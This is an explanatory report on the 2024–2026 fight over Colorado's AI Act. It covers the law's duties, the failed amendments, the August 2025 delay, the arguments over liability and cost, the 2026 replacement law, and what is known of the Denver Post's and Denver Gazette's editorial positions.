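# The Denver Post editorial board and the 2025 fight over Colorado's AI Act

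## The law, the August 2025 special session and the delay

The Colorado AI Act (SB24-205) was a 2024 state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, schooling and health care. No other state had passed rules so broad, but they never took effect. Lawmakers failed to amend the act in the spring of 2025, postponed it in a special session that August, and repealed and replaced it in May 2026. During 2025, the governor, the attorney general, technology companies, chambers of commerce, unions, consumer groups and newspaper opinion writers argued over whether to rewrite the law, delay it or leave it alone. The Denver Post's editorial board writes the newspaper's unsigned opinion pieces, separately from its reporters and guest columnists. The meaning of any position it took depends on the month, because the bill under discussion and the date the law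 would take effect kept changing.

### What the law required

Colorado's AI Act, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied mainly to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one with a significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got schooling, work, credit, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what terms. Software was a substantial factor if its output helped in making the decision and could change the result, even if a person signed off on the decision.

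The act imposed duties on developers, which build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, which use it on people. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as age, race or disability, that results from using an AI system.

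A 58-year-old in Aurora might apply for a dispatcher's job at a trucking company with 300 employees that screens every application with software licensed from a vendor. If the software scores her low, a recruiter who opens only the top-scoring files will never read hers.

As the developer, the vendor would have had to give the trucking company a summary of the data behind the software, its known limits and discrimination risks, a description of how it was tested for bias, and instructions for monitoring it. The vendor would also have had to post a public statement about its high-risk products. If its testing showed that the software had probably marked down older applicants, the vendor would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

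As the deployer, the trucking company would have needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. It would also have needed a written impact assessment covering the software's purpose, the data it takes in and produces, any risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about that risk. The company would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification.

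Before the decision, the applicant would have received a notice that an AI system would help make it, with a plain description of the system and a contact at the company. After rejecting her, the company would have given her the main reasons, including how far the software contributed, what type of data it used and where the data came from. If the software had wrongly recorded a three-year gap in her work history, she could have corrected the error. She could also have appealed the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

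She could not have sued under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it, as a matter of consumer protection law. A company that had followed the act's steps would have started with a presumption in its favor. It could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem through testing, user feedback or internal review while following a recognized risk framework. The act did not change her rights under older discrimination law, where neither the presumption nor the defense applied.

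The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement, provided that they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. They would still have had to use reasonable care, give the notices and offer the appeal. The law treated banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules.

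### From the signature to the failed amendment

The House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8, 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed it on May 17. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged SB 24-205* quotes his letter to lawmakers, in which he placed Colorado "among the first in the country" to attempt regulation on such a scale. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that in the same letter Polis also pointed out flaws in the law, chiefly the burden on business and the risk to innovation. In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's chief sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to address some of the concerns. They were also willing to delay enforcement, according to *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*,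 from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, introduced the promised revision, SB25-318, only about a week before the last days of the 2025 session. The bill, titled *Consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, conceded a good deal to business. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, and it tied "algorithmic discrimination" to violations of existing anti-discrimination statutes. It also exempted some developers of freely available models and delayed enforcement by the attorney general until January 1, 2027.

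SB25-318 would have removed the right of appeal from "competitive" decisions, in which choosing one person means refusing another. The Aurora applicant would have lost her appeal once the trucking company filled its only opening. The bill would also have added some protections, including a requirement that impact assessments consider accessibility and labor law.

The bill reached a Senate committee on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists no witnesses who spoke in favor. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, bankers and two national technology trade groups asked for amendments, and the state AFL-CIO was neutral. Rodriguez then moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which in Colorado kills it, and the committee agreed by 5 votes to 2.

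That day a group of officials sent a letter asking lawmakers to delay the 2024 act until January 2027. Their central claim, quoted in National Law Review, was that "more time is needed" to make the law effective and workable. Polis, Weiser and Denver Mayor Mike Johnston called for a delay that spring. On May 6, a day before the session ended, House Democrats tried and failed to add a postponement to an unrelated bill, so the starting date remained February 1, 2026.

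### Four bills in six days

Polis called the legislature back on August 21, mainly to address a budget shortfall but also to consider the AI law. Before the session, Rodriguez said, "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). He had meant to spend the summer preparing for January.

Lawmakers introduced four competing bills. Their numbers cause some confusion because early news reports used provisional ones. Route Fifty's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* (2025), for instance, refers to House Bill 25B-4 and Senate Bill 25B-12, which became HB25B-1009 and SB25B-008.

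Two of the four bills failed in committee on the first day. SB25B-008, from Republican Senator Mark Baisley, would have repealed the 2024 act and applied existing discrimination law "regardless" of the technology involved, according to the bill text in the Colorado General Assembly's *Technology-neutral Anti-discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*. A Senate committee rejected it 3 to 2, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). HB25B-1009 would have kept the act but limited it to employment and public safety and moved its effective date to August 1, 2027. It would also have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. A House committee rejected it 8 to 4, according to the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025).

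HB25B-1008 lasted longer. It had industry backing and sponsors from both parties, including Democratic Representative Michael Carter. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025) replaced the 2024 duties with a requirement to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and left the rest to existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. A person could still have filed a civil rights complaint against the developer of a discriminatory system. A few days later, industry refused to accept liability for customers' violations as well.

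The fourth bill was Rodriguez's own, SB25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act. An early draft, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), removed the reasonable-care duty, the impact assessments and the appeal, and relied on disclosure and liability instead. The trucking company would have had to tell the applicant the name and version of the software before using it. Within 30 days of using it, the company would have had to give her a list of the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced her score. She could also have inspected and corrected her data.

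The draft also made developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system "facilitated," so an injured person could collect all the damages from either one. If the applicant won $100,000 for age discrimination, she could collect all of it from the software vendor, even if the trucking company was mostly to blame. The draft expressly set aside Colorado's usual rule, which limits each defendant's liability to its own share of fault.

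A developer could avoid joint liability by proving that the customer had misused the product and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to show either that it had not intended the misuse and could not have foreseen it, or that its disclosures had ruled it out.

The bill got a far more favorable reception at its August 21 hearing than SB25-318 had in May. AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports, disability groups and the AFL-CIO spoke for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). The Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and two offices of Polis's administration asked for amendments. The committee advanced the bill 4 to 3.

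### The Sunday deal and its collapse

By the night of Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had an agreement. The framework simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers would share liability, according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. Michael Simon writes in *Colorado's AI Act*, a *Business Law Today* article, that Rodriguez had given up the list of twenty characteristics and offered a three-month delay.

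The attempt at reform failed over the liability clause. During the Senate debate, Rodriguez had removed the developers' safe harbor. Simon says, fairly, that the industry found the resulting exposure unacceptable, but the new wording did not make developers liable for everything. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* reported a version in which joint liability applied only under certain conditions, including that the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose. The vendor could have been liable if the trucking company had bought the software to screen applicants and used it for that, but the case against the vendor would have been much weaker if the company had used a shift-scheduling tool to reject people. The important change for vendors was that they lost the specific defense, including the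 credit for having taken every reasonable precaution.

On Monday morning the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025) urged members to tell their senators to oppose the amendment, arguing that developers neither deal with consumers nor have the data needed to spot a discriminatory decision. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short." Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reports that Rodriguez blamed large technology companies for the deal's failure. He withdrew the liability amendment, but too late to save the agreement. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 act and the rewrite, took her name off the bill that night.

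Lawmakers could not end the session until they had settled the AI question, and delay was the only option left. "Give us some breathing room," Carter said in The Colorado Sun (2025). His own bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025), had already been amended to do nothing but postpone the 2024 act to October 1, 2026. It stalled in the House on August 25, the date of the last action recorded on FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *HB 25B-1008* (2025).

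Rodriguez did the same to SB25B-004, striking out the rewrite and changing each "February 1, 2026" in the existing law to June 30, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 25B-004*, Senate text, 2025). Procedure may partly explain the choice of June 30, since the bill's title had described its measures as "effective no later than June 30, 2026" from the first draft. Baisley, who four days earlier had wanted the whole act repealed, joined the shortened bill as a sponsor.

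According to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), the Senate passed the bill on August 25, the House passed it on August 26, the session's last day, and Polis signed it on August 28. The bill moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, a delay of 149 days, or one day short of five months. Simon calls this a four-month delay, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* calls it five. Every duty in the 2024 act stayed in place but would start on the later date.

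An Axios Denver analysis of state records, which Simon quotes, found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired "roughly 150 lobbyists" to shape Rodriguez's bill. Simon, who favors the act, elsewhere restates this as industry mobilizing more than 150 lobbyists. The analysis does not support that claim, because the quoted figure is approximate and does not separate the lobbyists by side, although Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives were among those that hired several.

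### What followed

The legislature repealed the law within nine months of the session, which Simon had taken as proof that the law would last. In the meantime, pressure had also come from outside the state. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court over Colorado's.

Lawmakers then passed a replacement, SB26-189, with support from Democrats and Republican leaders, CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* reported. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old act was due to start, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the new law covers automated decision-making technology. The Aurora applicant could ask for the personal data that the software used, correct factual errors in it, and request "meaningful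 human review" of her rejection. The attorney general still enforces the law, but must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The law also addresses the problem that wrecked the August deal by setting out how developers and deployers divide the fault when someone brings a discrimination claim under existing law. It creates no new right to sue.

Much of the practical detail depends on the attorney general's rules. The 2024 act had allowed, but not required, the office to write rules on notices, impact assessments and the companies' defenses. Greenberg Traurig warned in 2025 that changing the law in spring 2026 would leave the office little time to write rules before June 30. The January 2027 date gave it seven and a half months from Polis's signature, instead of less than seven weeks under the old date.

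## The arguments for rewriting, delaying or keeping the law

Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the 2024 act, told a Senate committee that it was "problematic" and that Rodriguez's spring revision was "inadequate" to repair it (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). He recommended delaying the act for a year unless lawmakers could fix it before the session ended, but he did not ask them to repeal it.

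### The case for change

Weiser objected mainly to the duties on deployers. He argued that so much ordinary software now contains AI that a law on its use reaches organizations of every kind, many of them unprepared to write an impact assessment. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they were using AI in a consequential decision, while developers did the assessments, since they design products for expected uses. He would have exempted startups, including those with no more than $10 million in capital raised, $5 million in revenue and five years in existence. Policing every deployer would also have been "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. Under his approach, the vendor would have assessed the software that screened the Aurora applicant, and the trucking company would only have had to tell her that it was using the software.

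Singer (2025) made the business case against the act in *Colorado's AI Law Won't Work*, an opinion piece on the Boulder Chamber's website. He argued that the act's definitions were vague and that small and mid-sized companies could not explain statistical black-box models that other firms had trained. He wrote that careful companies would struggle to comply and that the worst offenders might still escape. He also said that some firms in health care, education and clean energy were already staying away or planning to leave "because they can't survive the ambiguity," but he named none. He proposed a shorter law that would require that people be told when they are dealing with AI, explicitly apply civil rights law to AI, rule out "the AI did it" as an excuse, and give the attorney general tools to pursue deception.

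After the August session, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Technology Association similarly wrote in Colorado Politics' *From pause to possibility* that badly designed or rushed rules discourage investment and leave responsible employers exposed.

Good evidence supported the complaint that the act was vague, because the state's own offices disagreed about what it covered. In 2024 the Judicial Department took it to cover any work that a computer completed without a human, while the legislature's nonpartisan analysts read it more narrowly, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). In August 2025 state agencies still disagreed about which of their systems it covered, so a trucking company with 300 employees was unlikely to be more certain. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* gives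 a weaker example, software that filters out incomplete job applications. A filter that discards an application plainly changes the result, so the example mostly shows how broad the act was.

Reason Foundation also objected that statistical patterns alone could count as discrimination under the act, whereas most Colorado cases require proof of intent. This objection is less convincing because the act covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, wording that can be read as adding no new standard.

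### The case for keeping the protections

Supporters of the law focused on people who are turned down without knowing why. The day before the special session, the ACLU of Colorado and its allies said that companies use hidden systems to decide who gets a job, an apartment or medical care, and that people often cannot tell when a system has rejected them because of wrong or biased information. The Aurora applicant already had rights under discrimination law, but without a notice she would have had little reason to think of using them.

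The privacy group EPIC (2025) argued that Rodriguez's AI Sunshine Act preserved the three rights it considered most important: to know that an algorithmic system is being used in a consequential decision, to get an explanation of the result, and to see and correct the personal data behind it. The Colorado General Assembly's hearing record shows that the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an anti-poverty group, also testified for the bill. In all, more than 50 civil society organizations supported it, according to Government Technology.

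The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted the 2024 act kept and strengthened. Writing after the August delay, it defended the impact assessments because they make companies look for discrimination before anyone complains. It also wanted people to be able to sue, since no agency has the resources to pursue every violation. EFF argued that residents of Illinois and Texas have similar legal rights over their biometric data, but that Illinois residents have far more privacy in practice because they can sue violators.

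EFF also wanted to remove the presumption that a company had used reasonable care if it followed the act's steps. EFF feared the presumption would make discrimination harder to prove. This worry seems overstated, because the presumption did not apply to claims under older discrimination law.

### Divisions on both sides

The Sunshine Act, the bill consumer groups preferred in August, was also a rewrite of the law. Among other changes, it dropped the impact assessments that EFF valued. Before the session, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO and the legal group Towards Justice had warned lawmakers in a joint brief against making substantial changes, but all four then supported the bill.

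Civil society groups had reasons to compromise. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told IAPP he expected them to accept losing the appeal provision, a lighter duty of care and an end to reporting discrimination to the attorney general. In exchange, the Sunshine Act would place more responsibility on developers. EPIC described the bill as the result of negotiations with Colorado schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses, which mostly use AI rather than sell it. Not all of them supported it, and the Colorado Bankers Association was neutral at the hearing.

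Businesses were also divided. Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber, told IAPP that the law's opponents had not agreed on what to change, and that her own members would define a "friendly" bill differently. The chamber supported a delay while they worked this out. At the August hearing, the technology trade group NetChoice opposed the Sunshine Act outright, while the Colorado Chamber and others only asked for amendments. The Business Software Alliance had commended the original bill's sponsors for focusing on high-risk uses, in comments on file with the Colorado General Assembly.

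By August 24, some in the technology industry, which had attacked the 2024 act for a year, were discussing whether to let it take effect after all. Colorado Politics' *Senate committee gives green (well, maybe yellow) light to artificial intelligence bill* (2025) reported that the industry considered the Sunshine Act much worse, largely because its definitions covered far more than AI. Legislative analysts agreed that the new definition was broader. It included any computational process that used data analytics to produce a simplified output, such as a score, to assist a human decision.

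### How long to wait

Officials and business groups mostly wanted to delay the law by about a year. U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, all Colorado Democrats, were among those who signed the May letter seeking a delay until January 2027, Kiowa County Press reported. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a national trade group separate from the Colorado Technology Association, asked for a delay until "at least 2027." Their case was reasonable because the governor, the attorney general and the chief sponsor had all promised changes, and without a delay companies would have had to prepare for rules that might soon be replaced.

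Opponents of a delay thought that companies were using the time to weaken the law. The joint brief quoted by IAPP accused large technology companies and venture capital groups of changing their demands during negotiations and said that a delay "would reward these tactics." Representative Brianna Titone told the local television station Denver7, "It's not really about time" (*Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*). The original schedule gave companies more than 20 months between Polis's signature and the law's start date.

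Each postponement also left companies unsure for longer about which rules would apply, which was in tension with the Consumer Technology Association's demand for a "predictable" environment.

The five-month delay passed 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate, and Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Three days later, *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) warned that the industry would use another legislative session to weaken the law or have it repealed. Legislators repealed the law in 2026, as Oduro had warned, but the delay also gave them time to write a law that could pass, as its supporters had hoped.

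Rodriguez sounded torn about the replacement. He said it "strikes an appropriate balance," according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026), but in Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, he called it less comprehensive and said, "I am not happy with that."

### Who pays when a system discriminates

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce argued that the employer makes the hiring decision and should be responsible for it. It warned that under joint and several liability, a business 5% at fault could have to pay 100% of the damages. In the Aurora applicant's $100,000 case, the vendor could owe her the full amount instead of $5,000 if it was 5% at fault. The chamber pointed out that the same could happen to an employer only slightly at fault.

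Supporters replied that developers should have a reason to prevent bias in the systems they sell. The ACLU of Colorado said that shared responsibility would encourage developers to work with their customers to prevent it, and that a developer could avoid responsibility by showing that the customer had misused the system. But Rodriguez removed that defense on the Senate floor before the chamber issued its warning, so the chamber's example fit the amended bill better than the ACLU's description did.

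Each side was partly right about who could prevent the harm, since the vendor knows how it built and tested the software and the trucking company knows who applied and whom it hired. If each company is liable only for its own share of the fault and the trucking company goes bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the vendor's $5,000.

Weiser wanted to shift responsibility for impact assessments toward developers, and Titone wanted to shift liability as well. Developers "are the ones that really have the ultimate responsibility," Titone said, according to the news site Colorado Newsline. Even HB25B-1008, the bill with industry backing, would have required AI contractors to cover claims against public bodies that resulted from the contractors' own violations, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025).

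The 2026 replacement law took a middle position on who is liable for discrimination. A developer is not liable for discrimination that arises when a customer uses its system in a way the developer did not intend, document, market or contract for, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's discrimination liability, so a powerful vendor cannot pass its share to its customers.

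### How much to tell the person

The strongest technical objection was to the Sunshine Act's list of twenty personal characteristics, which the Consumer Technology Association said was probably "not technologically feasible" to produce. The association also doubted that companies could comply with many of the data access and correction requirements. Samuel Jay, who directs digital learning at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told Denver7 that developers also feared losing a market advantage if they had to reveal their training data.

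The state's analysts evidently assumed that at least some systems could produce the list. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that probation offices would give it to about 71,000 people a year. It also estimated that one in ten would challenge the findings and that each challenge would take 90 minutes, a substantial burden that would require six full-time employees. The estimate is weaker evidence about complex machine-learning models, where ranking the influences on a single decision can be much harder than for a simple risk score.

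The objection was weaker against the 2024 act, which required only the main reasons for a decision and basic facts about the system's part in it. Singer overstated this requirement, writing that the act expected companies to explain "exactly how complex machine learning models make decisions." The trucking company could have told the applicant that a low score, based partly on a supposed gap in her work history, had kept her out of the interviews. It would not have needed to explain the model's internal calculations.

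Business groups preferred a simple notice that a person was dealing with AI, which was the main new consumer duty in HB25B-1008. EPIC dismissed the bill as merely repeating existing law, a slight overstatement because the bill also added the notice and the contract terms for public bodies. But the notice applied to systems that interact with consumers, and the Aurora applicant might never have interacted with the software that ranked her. She also would not have learned why she was rejected, which was her main question.

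### What compliance would cost

Polis's administration said the act would be expensive for the state itself. His budget director, Mark Ferrandino, put the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said it could reach $6 million, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Even the highest figure was about 0.5% of the $1.2 billion revenue shortfall that the special session had to address.

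Titone was baffled because legislative analysts had said in 2024 that the act needed no appropriation. "I just don't get it," she told Denver7. The analysts had assumed that the act did not clearly apply to existing state systems, most of which followed human-programmed rules, and that agencies would ask for money later if they adopted AI. The Judicial Department disagreed even then and estimated that the act would cost it about $674,000 in the first year.

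Colorado Legislative Council Staff explained that by August 2025, many ordinary software products had gained generative AI features and agencies had begun to catalog them. This helps explain why the estimates rose, but it does not confirm the governor's total. Denver7 reported only one component of that total, the Judicial Department's estimate, which had doubled to at least $1.4 million.

Repealing the act would have saved very little from the existing budget. Analysts calculated that HB25B-1008 would reduce spending by about $35,000 in the first year and $67,000 a year after that. The Judicial Department had asked for seven positions to carry out the 2024 act, but lawmakers had funded only half a position. A repeal could still have avoided future requests.

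Analysts estimated that the Sunshine Act would also cost the state at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million a year after that, counting only the state's technology office and the courts. This is hard to reconcile with the ACLU of Colorado's claim that the bill would reduce obligations on public agencies. Rodriguez tried to lower the cost by moving some public disclosures to open records requests, but the change added $400,000, Colorado Politics reported.

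The much larger projection, of $5.5 billion in lost GDP and 30,000 lost jobs, was for the private economy. It comes from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that describes itself as nonpartisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise." In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) ran several scenarios through a standard regional economic model. The institute published the results on August 20, the day before the special session (Common Sense Institute, 2025). All the figures below are for 2030.

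| What the study assumed | Jobs lost or not created | Lost GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to GDP growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Human resources compliance costs rise by $99.4 million | 1,480 | $171 million |
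| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The percentages in the first two rows come from a study of venture capital in the European Union after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its broad privacy law. It found that the average deal raised 39.6% less money. Young and colleagues called the 764-job result "more likely" than the 328-job one. They then applied roughly the same 40% reduction to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector, which made the job figure about forty times larger.

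They offered no evidence for that last step. Venture capital mainly funds young companies, while much of a technology sector's output comes from established firms that do not depend on it. The European law also governs almost any company that handles personal data, whereas Colorado's act was about AI used in consequential decisions. The study presented 30,359 as a figure that job losses "could reach," and its detailed results described slower job growth rather than layoffs. For comparison, it put the state's total job growth in 2024 at 22,100.

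The 40,000-job scenario instead assumes a 1% rise in costs. Young and colleagues chose that figure partly because they had little data on what the act would cost, and they called it "highly conservative." They applied it across finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. But the act treated banks and insurers as compliant if they already followed comparable rules, and finance and insurance account for almost a third of the projected losses.

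The study's summary also mistakenly gives $8.9 billion as lost personal income. In the detailed results, that figure is lost business sales, and the loss of personal income is $4.1 billion. The study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, so its total doesn't include any benefit from fewer wrongful rejections.

Compliance still would not have been cheap. Companies would have needed lawyers, auditors and staff time, and some may have changed their plans in anticipation of the act. A later opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report as evidence that the law had helped cause a "tech-exodus," and repeated the $5.5 billion and 30,000-job figures as "one estimate." The act never took effect, so any company that left was reacting to expected rules rather than actual compliance costs.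 The 30,000-job figure is best treated as the result of an extreme assumption rather than as a forecast.

### Whether to leave it to Congress

Polis thought a national law would be better. In a statement quoted by the opinion site Complete Colorado (2025), he argued that a patchwork of state rules can hold back innovation and competition, and that protecting people from AI discrimination is "better considered and applied by the federal government." A company that sells hiring software in every state has an obvious interest in following one set of rules.

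Weiser agreed that national leadership would be ideal but said Congress had shown it could not provide it on privacy, social media or AI. He said this left states with a "second best strategy" or no serious discussion at all. The record supports him. The Common Sense Institute, which did not defend the act, counted more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2025 Congress, none of which passed. The trade group Chamber of Progress thought Colorado's civil rights laws already covered algorithms and lawmakers could close any gaps sector by sector.

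Calls for federal action could mean new protections or limits on state laws. Polis had asked for federal protection against discrimination, but he also supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, as Oduro pointed out. The proposal, which Congress dropped in July 2025, would have prevented a patchwork of state laws but given the Aurora applicant no new protection.

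After xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged the 2024 act in court, Weiser agreed in spring 2026 to suspend enforcement, according to Kiowa County Press. Rodriguez described the weaker law that replaced it as a response to the Trump administration's different direction on AI.

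## What newspaper editorials said, and what is known of the Denver Post's

It is unclear what position the Denver Post's editorial board took in these disputes during 2025. The editorials were not available, and a search of other outlets' coverage and of statements by lawmakers, business groups and consumer groups found no independent account of one. There is therefore no basis for saying whether the board wanted lawmakers to rewrite, delay or keep the AI Act, or that it changed its mind.

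The gap does not show that the board said nothing. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's press roundup, *In the News* (2025), lists no Post editorial in its August 28 edition, just after the special session, or in the next week's edition. But neither edition includes any Denver Post article, although the Post reported on the fight. The roundups mostly collect items that mention the chamber or its staff, so they could easily have left out an editorial.

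### News reports and guest columns

The Post's news coverage is easier to trace, but it is not evidence of what the board thought. *AI* (2025), published on the political blog Colorado Pols the day before the session, quoted at length from a Post story by the reporter Seth Klamann. He wrote that two bills were most likely to advance, Rodriguez's rewrite and the industry-backed House bill sponsored by Representative William Lindstedt. Critics accused the first of "doing too much" and the second of doing too little to protect consumers. Klamann was reporting what each camp said about the other, not the newspaper's own view, and he drew partly on a fact sheet from lobbyists who supported Lindstedt's bill.

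The same caution applies to Klamann's May 2026 story, *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*. He wrote that the replacement law "rewrites and softens" the old one, which is a reporter's description of a change in legal duties. The syndication site ArcaMax ran the story under "News & Features."

Guest columns express the views of the people who sign them. The Colorado Sun printed a notice below a guest column by Shannon (2026), the founder of a Denver AI group, saying that neither its columnists nor its editorial writers speak for its reporters. Singer argued that the act would not work in a guest opinion for Boulder's Daily Camera, which the Boulder Chamber reposted, but we cannot tell from it what the Camera's own editors thought. Caldara (2025), who runs the Independence Institute, a Denver think tank, called the law "horrid" in a signed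 column for Colorado Politics. If the Post printed similar columns, they would show only that its opinion editors found them worth printing.

The Denver Post is easy to confuse with the Denver Gazette, a different newspaper. An article in the Gazette also does not necessarily express the opinion of its editorial board. The chamber's September roundup lists a Gazette piece that called the technology industry the session's biggest winner and "a force to be reckoned with." The Gazette's editorial board, meanwhile, blamed Democrats for the session's failure.

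### The Gazette's case for repeal

The Gazette also wrote an editorial that circulated well beyond Colorado. Government Technology carried *Colorado Lawmakers Should Repeal Flawed AI Law* with a copyright line naming The Gazette of Colorado Springs, and Tribune Content Agency distributed it. The editorial is dated August 21, 2025, the day the session opened.

The paper backed Senator Mark Baisley's repeal bill. It argued that lawmakers had time only to "scrap the law entirely and start over another day," and that adjusting individual provisions of such a complex law would probably backfire. It also said that existing discrimination law arguably covered biased software already, and warned that the act was discouraging AI developers before it took effect. The bill failed on the afternoon of its committee hearing. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, Baisley began presenting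 it at about 3:30, and ten minutes later the committee took up a motion, which it voted down.

The following week, The Denver Gazette published *A special session in denial* (2025), signed "the gazette editorial board." The board spent most of it attacking Democrats over the state budget. On AI, it complained that lawmakers had "punted" in the spring and again in August, and said it had no confidence they would do better by June.

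The Denver Gazette's editorial board had hardened its position by October. In August it had allowed for starting over and had only suggested that Colorado might want to leave the matter to Congress. In October, *Hurdles to AI will cost Colorado* urged policymakers to "set aside all further attempts to regulate at the state level" and wait for a federal framework. In December, after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, *A presidential reprieve from Colorado’s bungled AI law* asked Polis to press the legislature to scrap the act and "punt to Congress," although the board had complained about punting in August.

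The October and December editorials repeat several sentences from the syndicated August piece almost word for word, so it is reasonable to treat them all as one line of argument, whichever Gazette published them.

The Gazette's board did not want the law rewritten, delayed or kept, a considerably tougher position than business groups took in public. In their September column for Colorado Politics, the Colorado Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association said the delay was "not a setback" and proposed to build on existing progress "rather than starting over." The chamber's Rachel Beck said its members had known that regulation was inevitable and were more than willing to comply, according to the September roundup.

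### Errors and thin evidence

The Gazette's editorial board got an important fact wrong when it wrote, in August and again in October, that Democrats had wrecked a compromise by defending "reckless liability provisions" in the 2024 law. The joint and several liability clause that dominated the August talks was not in that law. Simon describes it as something Rodriguez's bill would have added. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a business critic of the law, agreed. Its *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025) attributed the liability system to changes that "certain groups were seeking." A Gazette reader could have concluded that the delay preserved a harsh liability rule, when the rule had failed to pass.

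The board was right that the negotiations failed over liability, but Democrats were not solely responsible. The Denver Gazette's own news report, which the chamber quoted in its August roundup, said the chamber "pulled the plug on its efforts." Loren Furman, the chamber's president, disputed that there had ever been a deal, because her side had not agreed to one.

The claim that the act set "unattainable standards" is also hard to assess, because the editorials don't name the standards. A company could have met the act's central duty, reasonable care, without building a system free of bias. The act's vague definitions and the work of writing impact assessments were better grounds for complaint, and other critics argued both in detail.

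The August 21, October and December editorials all base their claims of economic harm on the same sentence from the Common Sense Institute, that the law "could impose severe economic costs on the state." The Gazette used it again in May 2026. None of the four editorials gives the institute's figures or mentions the assumptions behind them, which largely determined its highest estimates.

The October editorial added the views of a panel of national experts at a Denver Metro Chamber conference on choosing business sites. By the board's account, the panel complained about the state's process for approving AI-related projects. The AI Act did not require approval for projects, so the panel may well have identified a real obstacle that repealing the act would have left in place.

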